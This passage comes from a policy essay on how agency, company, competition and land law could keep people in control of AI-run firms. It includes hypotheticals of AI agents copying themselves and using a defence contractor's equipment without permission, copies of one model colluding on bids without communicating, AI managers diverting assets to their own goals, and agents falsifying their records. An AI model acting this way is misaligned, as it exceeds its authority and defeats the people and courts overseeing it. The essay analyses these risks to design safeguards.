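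The same limit applies to the valley where one company buys ninety of a hundred farms. Suppose the ninetieth family has a lawyer, a fair valuation and a month to reconsider, and still wants to sell. A judge applying contract law has no reason to stop the sale. The ten remaining families may lose their packing house as a result, but they cannot ask a court to cancel the contract because they are not parties to it. They would need a different kind of rule that takes the other eighty-nine sales into account.

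## Agency and company rules that keep people in charge

Contract law mostly protects the people who deal with an AI-run firm. The firm's owners can have a different problem. They may keep the company and its profits while AI agents make every decision. Suppose the hundred families in the valley had pooled their farms in a company instead of selling them. The company is worth $30 million, each family owns 1% of the shares, and an AI agent decides what to plant, buy and sell. The families still get all the benefit of the land, but they control it only if they can overrule or replace the agent.

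### Replacing the manager

*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) argues that people will not stay in charge of an AI economy just because they own its capital. The essay compares them to the landed aristocracy, which owned most capital and dominated politics when the Industrial Revolution began. Over the next century or two, the aristocracy lost most of its relative power because growth came from factories and railways, and much of the profit went to new owners. Diversifying would not fully protect modern investors from this, since index funds do not hold most start-ups.

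By the essay's arithmetic, the original owners' share of wealth falls whenever newcomers get any of the gains from growth. If newcomers get 1% of the new wealth each time the economy doubles, and then invest on the same terms as everyone else, the original owners' share takes about 138 doublings to halve. If newcomers get 50%, it takes fewer than three. But the newcomers in the Industrial Revolution were people. As long as AI systems cannot own property, this part of the argument shows only that old fortunes shrink relative to new ones.

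People could own every share of a company and still have little control over it. Managers know their company from the inside and think about it all day, while investors spread their money and attention over many companies. The essay argues that, in practice, ownership mostly lets investors prevent the worst abuses. AI agents would widen the gap between managers and owners, especially in new industries that the owners barely understood. The essay accepts that people might live much better than they do now, but it recommends keeping AI agents to limited tasks under human oversight and sees little economic reason to build agents with long-term goals of their own.

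Shareholders elect the directors, who can switch the agent off. This should be easier than dismissing a human chief executive, who may have a long contract and loyal colleagues, but the owners first have to know that something is wrong. If the agent's poor decisions cost the valley company 2% of its value a year, it loses $600,000, or $6,000 per family. A $50,000 investigation would be worthwhile for the families together, at $500 each, but no family would pay for it alone. A shareholder with 10% of the company might pay for it, because that shareholder would be losing $60,000 a year.

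The owners also need to judge what they find. After twenty years, the families may no longer know enough about farming to tell whether a loss came from a bad decision or bad weather. They could ask a second AI agent to check the first, but the two may make the same mistakes if they run on the same model.

Finally, the company must be able to afford to replace the agent. Suppose it earns $1.5 million a year with the agent and would earn $1.2 million with human managers. Families with no debts could accept $3,000 less each in return for more say. But if the company owes $1.3 million a year in interest, switching would leave it unable to pay its lenders. The families would still have the legal power to replace the agent, but using it would put the farms at risk.

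### What agency law expects of an agent

An agent's actual authority is what the principal has told the agent to do, as the agent reasonably understands it. Apparent authority depends on what outsiders can reasonably believe from the principal's conduct. If a company makes someone its head of leasing, landlords can assume that this person may sign ordinary leases, and such a lease binds the company even if it privately told the person not to sign. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites a 2011 case for the rule that outsiders generally need not ask about the limits of an agent's authority unless something looks wrong.

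Human agents also owe their principal a duty of loyalty. A leasing manager who secretly takes $5,000 from a landlord has to hand the money to the company, and may lose the job and some pay as well. These penalties work because the manager has money and a career to lose.

Software has neither, and the duty does not bind it because it is not an agent in the legal sense. A company can tell its software to act loyally, but if the software fails to, the company can sue only a person or another company. Suppose the provider of a leasing agent also sells software to landlords, and the agent steers its users towards those landlords. A human broker would have to disclose that conflict, but the software provider might owe the company only what their contract promises, which could be very little. A law could require providers to disclose such conflicts.

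### Twenty leases within the limit

Suppose a company lets an AI agent sign leases of up to $50,000 each and expects it to sign about four. If the agent instead signs twenty leases of $45,000 each, it commits the company to $900,000 without exceeding its authority. This can happen even if the agent isn't trying to get around the limit, because if its task requires a lot of space, twenty small leases may be the best plan its instructions allow.

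| Extra rule (illustrative) | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative limit of $200,000 a month | The agent signs four leases and stops | It can sign four more next month |
| Weekly report to the directors | The directors can stop later leases | The agent may sign all twenty in a day |
| Human approval once the total passes $200,000 | The agent signs four, and a person decides on the other sixteen | The person may approve everything |

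A monthly limit slows the agent down, but it would still reach twenty leases in the fifth month. The limit may also block a good lease just because it was the fifth that month. Reporting takes little effort and works if the agent signs leases slowly. If it signed one each working day, it would have committed the company to $225,000 by the first report, and the directors would have time to stop the other $675,000. Human approval is the best of these rules for a company that wants to stay in control, as long as the approver sees the total as well as the next lease. Otherwise, the approver would have no more reason to refuse the twentieth $45,000 lease than the first.

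A spending limit on an AI agent should count the full term of each lease, because an agent that signs 20 leases at $45,000 a year for ten years has committed the company to paying $9 million. The limit should also cover all the company's agents together, because ten agents with separate limits of $200,000 could spend $2 million between them.

If the agent signs a fifth lease in breach of a private limit, the landlord can probably still enforce it, so the company needs signing software or a bank that will block the transaction. The directors also have to want the limit. If they want to buy the whole valley, agency law allows them to give their agent $900 million to spend.

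### One human director

Arbel and colleagues note that Delaware, the legal home of most of the largest US companies, requires corporate directors to be natural persons. An AI agent therefore cannot sit on a Delaware board. But the board can have a single member and can delegate most of its work.

Delaware law does not require a director to approve each purchase, so the earlier example of a manager with 29 seconds to approve each offer is less of a legal problem than it looks. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a way of learning about serious problems, and must not knowingly ignore warnings. A director who set the agent's budget and read a monthly summary would probably satisfy these duties. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from employees and outside experts, though it is unclear how far that protection covers a report by software.

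If the law requires a company to have a human director, one person could still fill that role at many AI-run firms. Someone who worked 2,000 hours a year for 200 companies would have ten hours for each. To preserve human control, lawmakers would have to specify what the director must be able to do. They could, for example, require that the director have access to the AI agent's records and the power to stop it, and cap the number of such firms one person may serve. These requirements would raise costs for small businesses, so it would make sense to apply them only to firms above a certain size.

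A firm can also avoid the rule by choosing another legal form. A US limited liability company (LLC) does not need a board. Its owners can run it or appoint managers, and its operating agreement can set most of the rules. Delaware lets the agreement remove the managers' duty of loyalty. Wyoming and Tennessee have gone further and recognise organisations governed partly by algorithms. Both states wrote their laws for blockchain projects, but the laws show that a legislature can recognise a company without requiring conventional human management.

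### Companies without people

Arbel and colleagues cite the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, who has argued that software could control an LLC without any human member. A person forms the company, signs an operating agreement that commits it to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws. This leaves a company that owns property but has no members. Many state laws dissolve an LLC that has had no members for some time, often 90 days, so the method depends on the agreement overriding that rule or another company becoming the member. In principle, two companies could own each other. Courts have hardly tested any of this.

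Another legal scholar, Lynn LoPucki, has called for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. A state could more simply ban memberless companies by requiring every LLC to name at least one living person as its ultimate owner. But memberless companies are probably the least important gap in company law, because a founder who withdraws gives up the profits, while one who stays a member can keep them and still leave every decision to the software. A memberless company might appeal more to someone who wanted software to pursue a cause after their death, much as donors once gave land to monasteries.

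Hidden ownership is a more practical problem. The founder of a Delaware LLC has to give the state a registered office and an agent to receive legal papers, but does not have to name the owners. Wyoming's rules are similar. A federal law was supposed to make most small companies report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes office. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies created in the United States, though some foreign companies still had to report. Arbel and colleagues list the exemption as still in place in January 2026. The database was never open to the public, so an orchard owner could not have used it to look up a buyer.

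Other countries disclose more about who owns companies. Britain has a public register of people with more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, or some other form of significant control. European Union countries also have ownership registers, although the EU's highest court ended unrestricted public access in 2022. These registers can help a tax office or a journalist discover that one investor controls fifty land companies.

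Ownership registers are less useful for finding out who makes a company's decisions. Five people who own 20% each would all fall below a 25% threshold, and the register can't list an AI agent that runs their company because the agent is not a person. A register designed for AI-run firms would also need to name the agents that can sign for the company and a person who can stop them.

### Tying actions to people and telling agents apart

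Arbel and colleagues begin with a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI agent improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models, and the home network ends up using a defence contractor's equipment without permission. Investigators cannot determine which program made that choice, partly because some of the programs no longer exist.

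The article distinguishes two kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties each AI action to a human principal, so that a victim knows whom to sue. "Thick" identification tells AI agents apart by their goals, so that penalties reach the agent that caused the harm. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need both, because people can't predict or supervise everything their agents do. Similarly, an employer can be sued for failing to supervise a violent employee, but the law also punishes the employee.

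They illustrate thick identification with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If everyone blames Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins share all their goals, either would willingly take the blame while the other kept the money. The law would have to treat them as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Knowing which case applies is much harder with a thousand copies of a program, which may have different instructions and disappear within minutes.

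Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or "A-corp", which people would own and AI agents would run:

- The owner registers the corporation and discloses who owns it. Later changes of ownership take effect only once the register records them.
- An AI manager receives a secret digital key that lets it act for the corporation. It can issue weaker credentials to other programs, such as permission to spend up to $100.
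- A bank or seller checks each credential against the public register before dealing with the program.
- Any action with a valid credential binds the corporation, which cannot argue that one of its programs exceeded its instructions.

The technology is ordinary, since browsers already check websites' certificates in a similar way. Investigators could also use the records to trace an action through the chain of credentials to the corporation and its owner. But the register would have to keep running totals, because if a credential allowed any contract up to $50,000, each of the twenty leases would pass regardless of their total.

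This deals with thin identification. For thick identification, Arbel and colleagues rely on the manager's need for money and computing power. An AI manager trying to keep the corporation's resources for its own goals will give broad powers only to programs that share those goals. Corporations with careless managers will lose their money and disappear. The survivors should then behave like single agents, which fines can deter. This prediction comes from economic theory, and nobody has yet tested it in an economy of such corporations.

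The owners would normally have limited liability, so they could lose only what they had invested. If someone put $10,000 into each of a hundred corporations, a farmer who won a $1 million judgment against one might collect only $10,000. Arbel and colleagues expect courts to hold owners personally liable for badly underfunded corporations, and they are willing to reconsider limited liability if it works badly in practice. Compulsory insurance would protect the farmer without a separate lawsuit against the owners.

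They think the law should eventually require AI agents that deal with the public to act through these corporations, and require businesses to check the agents' credentials. These requirements might begin in high-risk fields such as finance and health care. The credential would not normally show the other party the owner's name, so an orchard owner who received an offer would learn who was behind it only if the public could search the register.

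### Would the A-corp speed up disempowerment?

One objection to A-corps is that, if they succeed, AI agents could end up running much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation will go to someone in any case, and under present rules that may be the few companies that develop and own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the money to people who lose their jobs, or to everyone. A tax might discourage work less among AI agents than among people, because the agents may have no use for leisure. Voters could also keep AI out of critical sectors, or let a corporation grow only if it had a good record.

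The comparison is fair. A US company can already hide its owners and leave its decisions to software, and a government could much more easily tax or limit a registered corporation with known owners. But states could also require a human director with real duties alongside digital credentials and disclosed owners, an option the answer leaves out. This would keep most of the benefits of thin identification, since they come from the register and very few depend on removing people from management.

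The motive that makes A-corps easier to punish may also make them accumulate assets. Fines deter an AI manager because it wants to keep the corporation's assets, and competition favours corporations that hold on to what they have. In the flow model, this reluctance to sell means a low return flow. The human owners could demand dividends or close the corporation. However, Arbel and colleagues suggest that owners might let successful AI managers spend some of the assets on the managers' own goals, as a kind of salary. The managers would then gain some of the benefit of the assets as well as control over them.

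Voters may lose the power to tax or limit A-corps once governments depend less on people's work, so a legislature that created A-corps would do better to include the tax and the size limits in the same law. Without them, the proposal solves an accountability problem but makes it easier to run companies without people.

### Registration and licensing

Hadfield and Koh point out that legal identity has often come before property rights. In ancient Athens, a man had to be a registered citizen to own land or enforce a contract in court. AI agents have no comparable registration system, and Hadfield and Koh consider two ways to build one.

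The first would require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company that is legally accountable for everything the agent does. This is simple, and in the lease example it would put the cost on the company that set a poor limit. But the law rarely holds people responsible for harm they could neither foresee nor prevent. As instructions become as general as "go make $1 million", more of the harm agents cause will be of this kind. Strict accountability could discourage useful agents, although it would also give their users a strong reason to set narrower tasks.

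The second would treat the agent as a legal person with assets that a court could seize. The A-corp combines the two, since the corporation pays from its own assets but has human owners. It does more than full personhood to keep the benefits with people, but little to keep them in control.

A register could also record how agents behave. Hadfield and Koh ask whether one accidental breach should bar an agent permanently, and warn that agents might erase or falsify their records. They also suggest licences for agents in fields such as law and finance, like those people need. A state could extend this to agents that buy homes or farmland, and withdraw the licence of any agent that misled sellers. Licensing would not limit how much land an honest agent could buy.

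In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose a related system for agents that use a person's online accounts. The user could cancel the agent's authority at any time, and the agent could do only what the user was allowed to do. A website could refuse an uncertified agent, but could not refuse a certified one merely for being automated. In their economic model, a website's unlimited right to refuse agents discourages investment in useful ones, while an unlimited right to use agents leaves other people with some of the risks.

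The power to cancel would be valuable to shareholders too. The guaranteed access could be less welcome if lawmakers applied it to property websites, because a certified buying agent could then contact every seller on the site, and the site could not exclude it just for being software.

### Making developers pay

Several US proposals from late 2026 would put more responsibility on AI model developers. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI firms a duty of care but override state AI laws. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, presented in October, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

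Two Democrats and a Republican in the House then announced a broader plan, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would not override stronger state laws. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

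Developer liability would help most when the firm using the agent cannot pay. Suppose a firm has $50,000, and its agent lies to a farmer without being told to, costing the farmer $400,000. The farmer could recover at most $50,000 from the firm, but might recover the other $350,000 from the developer. Liability would also give developers a reason to build in spending limits and check that their models deal honestly with sellers. But developers might charge more or refuse to supply small firms, which could leave the best agents with the largest buyers.

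The twenty leases would probably fall outside such a law, because the company that used the agent bears the loss and the landlords got the contracts they agreed to. The valley's last ten families would have no claim either. If a company tells its agent to buy ninety farms and the agent does so honestly, the company gets what it intended, and the developer has no harm to pay for.

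## Rules that count many transactions together

Under an aggregation rule, courts or regulators consider a series of transactions, such as the ninety farm sales in the valley, together. Its drafters must decide what to count, over what period, and which buyers to treat as one. Lawmakers have already written such rules for company shares, businesses in the same industry, and land and homes.

### Buying a company a little at a time

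An investor can gain control of a listed company by buying small blocks of shares from thousands of people who don't know about each other's sales. Takeover rules take effect at different points.

| Rule | Trigger | Time window | Whose shares count | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US disclosure | More than 5% of a class of voting shares | Report within five business days | The investor's, plus those of anyone in the same group | Public filing, with penalties for not making it |
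| UK mandatory bid | 30% of votes | None | The investor's, plus those of anyone acting in concert | The investor must offer to buy all other shares at the highest price it paid in the past year |
| Australian limit on creeping takeovers | Going above 20% of votes | 3 percentage points in six months | The investor's and its associates' | A panel can order the sale of the excess shares |

The Australian rule limits how fast an investor can increase a stake, but it doesn't cap the total. An investor who has held 20% for six months can go to 23% at once, to 26% six months later, and past 50% after five years. The gradual increase gives other shareholders time to notice.

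The British mandatory bid rule protects owners who have not yet sold, but it does not reliably keep ownership spread out. If it applied to the valley, where each of the hundred farms is worth $300,000, a company buying its thirtieth farm would have to offer the other 70 families the highest price it had recently paid, which would come to about $21 million in all. The last ten families could then sell before the packing house closed. A company without $21 million would stop at 29 farms, but a richer one might own the whole valley sooner than it would have without the rule.

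### Buying up an industry

US competition law prohibits acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition. Companies generally have to report a deal in advance only if it is worth more than about $134 million, so a firm could buy a hundred medical practices for $5 million each without reporting any of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares enforcement with the Justice Department, accused U.S. Anesthesia Partners (USAP) of a scheme like this in 2023. According to the FTC (2026), USAP spent a decade buying nearly every large anaesthesia practice in Texas, raising Texans' costs by tens of millions of dollars a year. USAP's investor, Welsh Carson, settled first. It agreed to limit its involvement in USAP and to notify the FTC of certain future acquisitions, according to *FTC settles antitrust case against US Anesthesia Partners' parent company* in Becker's ASC Review.

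USAP reached its own settlement in principle in April 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas paused the FTC's case until 18 November (*Order on Motion for Stay*, 2026). *Antitrust case against USAP paused amid settlement talks* (Becker's ASC Review) reports that USAP would use the pause to make confidential changes, and that a separate private lawsuit will not reach trial until January 2028. When the judge paused the FTC's case, USAP was about fourteen years old and no court had decided whether its purchases were illegal.

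Three months after suing USAP, the FTC and the Justice Department published new Merger Guidelines, which explain how they decide whether to challenge a deal. Under the eighth guideline, quoted in National Law Review's *Promises Kept*, the agencies "may examine the whole series" when a merger is one of several. The guideline has no numerical trigger, time window or reporting requirement. To block or undo a deal, the agencies have to persuade a court, which does not have to follow the guidelines.

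The FTC and DOJ kept the 2023 Merger Guidelines under the Trump administration, according to Vedder Price's *FTC and DOJ Affirm Commitment to Biden-Era Merger Guidelines*. The guidelines' newer theories have had little testing. As of October 2025, no court had issued a written opinion in a merger challenge brought by this administration, according to Covington's *Considering Judicial Treatment of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*. Snyder (2026), in *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement*, calls the guidelines' effect on high-tech cases "a null result". The agencies also introduced a more demanding merger notification form, but a federal judge in Texas struck it down, according to Koenig (2026), in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*.

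Settlements have achieved more than judgments. In 2022, before the guidelines existed, JAB Consumer Partners was buying up veterinary clinics, and the FTC made it sell several of them. JAB also had to get approval before buying specialist clinics near its own in Texas and California. The approval requirement is more useful against a serial buyer because it covers deals too small to require reporting.

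Australia has put numbers on the idea. Since January 2026, companies have had to notify the competition regulator, the ACCC, of larger acquisitions and wait for approval. The ACCC's *About thresholds and exemptions* sets out two tests that add up a buyer's acquisitions of similar businesses over three years:

- If the buyer and target together have Australian revenue of at least A$200 million, the buyer must notify once the acquired businesses' combined revenue reaches A$50 million.
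- If the buyer's own group has revenue of at least A$500 million, the figure is A$10 million.

According to Chambers and Partners' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), a deal completed without the required approval is void, though a bill introduced in July 2026 would change the consequences of failing to notify.

A buyer can stay under these limits by spreading out its purchases. Suppose a very large company buys one clinic a year, each with revenue of A$2.4 million. No three-year period contains more than four purchases, or A$9.6 million of revenue, so the company never has to notify. After twenty years it has bought clinics with A$48 million of revenue. The rules also don't count earlier purchases of businesses with revenue below A$2 million, so the company could buy a hundred clinics with revenue of A$1.9 million each in one year without notifying.

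The regime also exempts most purchases by businesses that mainly buy, sell, lease or develop land. A firm that bought farms to rent out would usually be exempt. Under a separate rule, Coles and Woolworths, the two largest supermarket chains, must give notice when they buy land above a certain size, whatever its value.

More fundamentally, competition law does not count the families' loss of their land, by itself, as a harm to competition. A company that owned every farm in the valley might still grow only a tiny share of the country's wheat, so shoppers would pay no more for bread.

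### Ceilings on land

From the 1950s, India's states capped the farmland one family could own, required large owners to declare their holdings, and took the excess to give to poorer households. Many owners put fields in the names of relatives or nominees before officials could count them. The ceilings redistributed less than 2% of India's farmland. In 2000 the economists Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found no clear effect on poverty from the ceilings, but they found that some other land reforms, such as stronger rights for tenants, had reduced it.

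Fewer than 500 owners hold half of Scotland's private rural land. Under the country's Land Reform Act of 2025, ministers can require anyone selling from a holding of more than 1,000 hectares to sell the land in separate lots if that would be more likely to help a local community. Owners of such holdings also have to publish plans for the land and consult local people. The Act is too new to have changed ownership much.

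The Act sets no limit on how much land one buyer can own. A firm could buy twenty separate estates of 900 hectares each and hold 18,000 hectares. The power to divide a holding, like a right of first refusal, applies only when the owner sells.

### The American limit of 350 homes

The U.S. Congress' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act* bars a for-profit company that controls at least 350 single-family homes from buying another, unless an exception applies. The Act became law on 11 July 2026 without President Trump's signature. The ban starts on 7 January 2027 and expires fifteen years later, according to Latham & Watkins' *21st Century ROAD to Housing Act Becomes Law* (2026).

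The limit applies to the total number of homes a company controls, however long it took to acquire them, so an agent cannot stay under it by buying slowly. Large investors must tell the US housing department each year how many homes they control and in which cities. The maximum penalty for an illegal purchase is $1 million or three times the price, whichever is greater. Latham & Watkins point out that the Act does not expressly apply this penalty to investors who fail to report.

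The exceptions are broad. Large investors can still buy or build new houses to rent out, and can buy run-down ones if they spend at least 15% of the price on improvements. They can also buy from one another and don't have to sell, so a house that one of them owns today may never return to a family.

An earlier Senate version would have required investors to sell many of the excepted homes to individual buyers within seven years. Congress removed this requirement after industry groups argued that it would reduce construction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Institutional Investors and Single-Family Housing* (2026). In the flow model, a seven-year deadline would return at least a seventh of those homes each year, so Congress dropped the part of the bill that would have increased return flow the most.

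### What happened when cities kept investors out

There is no evidence yet on the effects of the American ban, and nationally it may have little effect. About 16% of single-family homes are rented, and investors with more than 350 homes own roughly 5% of those rentals, or less than 1% of all single-family homes. But large investors own about a quarter of the rented houses around Atlanta. The Congressional Research Service describes mixed findings on prices. Some researchers found that large investors made houses less affordable, while a Philadelphia Federal Reserve study of selected markets found only a modest effect.

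The best evidence on a ban comes from the Netherlands. Since January 2022, Dutch cities have been able to bar buyers of owner-occupied homes from renting them out for four years, according to Korevaar (2025), *Real Estate Investors and Housing Policy*. Rotterdam applied the ban to homes worth less than €355,000 in 16 of its 71 neighbourhoods, according to Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Study Erasmus School of Economics consulted by the Telegraph*.

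Investors' purchases in those neighbourhoods fell by 73%, and first-time buyers replaced most of those investors. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Investor ban boosts homeownership without hurting housing prices* reports that the share of owner-occupied homes rose by one percentage point in 2022. House prices rose slightly over the next two quarters, perhaps because buyers expected the neighbourhoods to improve. The researchers found no sign that investors had moved to neighbouring areas. But many investors across the country had rushed to buy in December 2021, just before cities could impose bans.

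Tenants did worse. *Buy-to-Live vs. Buy-to-Let* (Francke, Hans and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that rents rose because there were fewer homes to rent. The new owners were richer than the tenants they replaced. Nationally, about 42% of people living in homes investors had bought to rent out were born abroad, compared with 9% in owner-occupied homes.

The Dutch rule restricts what a buyer can do with the home, without counting the buyer's other purchases, so it applies to an investor's first flat as much as to the five-hundredth. This makes it much harder to avoid by splitting purchases between companies, but it also stops a couple from buying one flat to rent out.

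### Four hundred companies and one agent

Suppose a law stops any company from owning more than 1,000 homes in a region. Four hundred companies then buy 25 homes each, all using copies of the same AI agent. No company comes near the limit, but together they own 10,000 homes. If each company costs $500 a year to maintain, dividing the purchases this way costs $200,000 a year, or $20 per home.

A law that applied to each company separately would have no effect. The American limit also counts homes that a company controls "in concert" with others, but it does not define the phrase. Whether several companies' homes are counted together therefore depends on what links the companies.

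| Link between the companies | Does the 350-home limit count them together? | Is it illegal if they avoid bidding against each other? |
|---|---|---|
| One parent company owns them all | Yes | No, because the law treats them as one business |
| Separate owners let one management company run all the agents | The manager's total is 10,000, but the owners' position is unclear | Yes, if the owners agreed to it |
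| Separate owners give their agents a shared plan | Probably | Yes |
| Separate owners use the same model and nothing else | Probably not | Probably not |

If a single parent company owns more than 25% of each company that holds the homes, it controls those companies under the Act, unless it is a passive investor. The first fourteen companies would bring the parent's total to 350 homes, and the other 9,650 purchases would be illegal unless exceptions applied. The maximum penalty of $1 million per illegal purchase would total $9.65 billion, more than three times the cost of those homes at $300,000 each.

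If one rich individual owned all the companies directly, the government would also have to show that the companies were acting in concert, because the Act's definition of a large investor covers legal entities, not people. The owner's instructions to all of the companies should be strong evidence of this.

The Act's management test matters more for AI-run firms. A company also controls a home if it has "primary authority" over important investment or management decisions about it. A business that ran the agents for 400 unrelated owners could therefore control 10,000 homes without owning any. The agent could not be the large investor, because it is not a legal entity. The ban might not stop the purchases, because the small companies would take title, not the manager. To apply the ban, a court would have to find that the manager was buying indirectly or that the companies were acting in concert.

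If separate owners had their agents divide the homes among the owners, the owners would risk prosecution for bid rigging. The Justice Department won convictions against dozens of property investors for rigging bids at foreclosure auctions in northern California after the 2008 financial crisis. Those investors had to talk to each other, which left witnesses and messages.

Copies of one model might coordinate their bids without communicating. Each could bid only on the homes nearest its own company's address, predicting that the other copies would do the same. A seller would then get one offer instead of 400. US law on collusion between competitors generally requires some kind of agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. When the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, it relied on landlords having shared private data through the program, which is stronger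 evidence of an agreement than merely using the same software.

A rule that counted everyone who uses the same model as one buyer would be far too broad. Thousands of families might use the same model to help them find a house without having a common plan or sharing profits.

A narrower rule could require each company buying a home to name on the deed its main owners, the business that operates its agent, and anyone else who gives the agent instructions. Companies that shared an operator and bought in the same region would count as one buyer unless they showed they were independent. British takeover rules already use a similar presumption for companies in the same group. An independent company could rebut the presumption with its agent's records, which would show a separate budget and instructions.

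Without such a rule, officials might not notice the 400 companies. A company that believed it had to count only its own 25 homes would not file an annual report under the American law. The Congressional Research Service notes that subsidiaries and joint ownership already make it hard to tell from property records who owns rented houses. An ownership register would help officials identify a common owner, but not a common operator.

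### What these rules would cost

Any threshold gives buyers a reason to stay just below it. A tax that rose with the size of a holding would remove the sudden jump at 350 homes, but an owner could still save money by dividing the homes between companies. A tax therefore needs rules for linking buyers as much as a ban does.

Reporting also takes time and money. Australia's regulator received 158 notifications and waiver applications in the new regime's first quarter, far above its earlier rate, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *New merger regime first quarter insights*. Lawmakers usually respond by exempting small deals, which are the ones a serial buyer would use. For homes, it would be cheaper to add the names to the deed that buyers already file. If this cost $20 per deed, the 400 companies would pay $200,000 on homes worth $3 billion.

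Limits may also keep land from people who would use it better. In the Philippines, a reform that began in 1988 capped farms at five hectares and restricted sales of the land it redistributed. The economists Tasso Adamopoulos and Diego Restuccia estimated that the reform reduced average farm size by 34% and farm productivity by 17%. Five hectares is a very low cap, so this is weak evidence against a limit of 350 homes. Still, large landlords can often build and repair houses more cheaply than small ones. The American law keeps some of that benefit by letting large landlords add new houses and repair run-down ones.

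Opponents also expect bans to hurt tenants without helping many buyers. *Senate Housing Package Advances as Investor Ban Draws Opposition*, from the Real Estate Roundtable, an industry group, cites a Brookings analysis that predicted higher rents and very few extra homes for sale. Evidence from Rotterdam supports the prediction about rents more than the one about homes for sale.

Sellers could lose too, because a limit removes bidders. Average prices in Rotterdam did not fall, but an average can hide losses to owners who must sell quickly. Suppose a bank will foreclose on a house in 30 days. An investor offers $270,000 in cash, and a family offers $290,000 but needs 60 days to arrange a mortgage. If the law excludes the investor, the owner may lose the house at auction. If the law also makes the bank wait another 30 days, the owner can sell to the family for $20,000 more than the investor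 offered.

In the valley, most of the cost of a 30-farm limit would fall on the 60 families who would have sold to the company after it reached the limit. If their next-best offers were $280,000 instead of $300,000, they would lose $1.2 million in total. The last ten families would gain, because 70 farms would still be sending crops to the packing house. If its closure would otherwise have halved the value of their farms, the limit would save them $1.5 million. If the fall in value were small enough, or the gap between the company's offer and the next one large enough, the limit would cost the valley's families more than it saved them. It could then be justified only as a way to keep control of the land spread among many owners.
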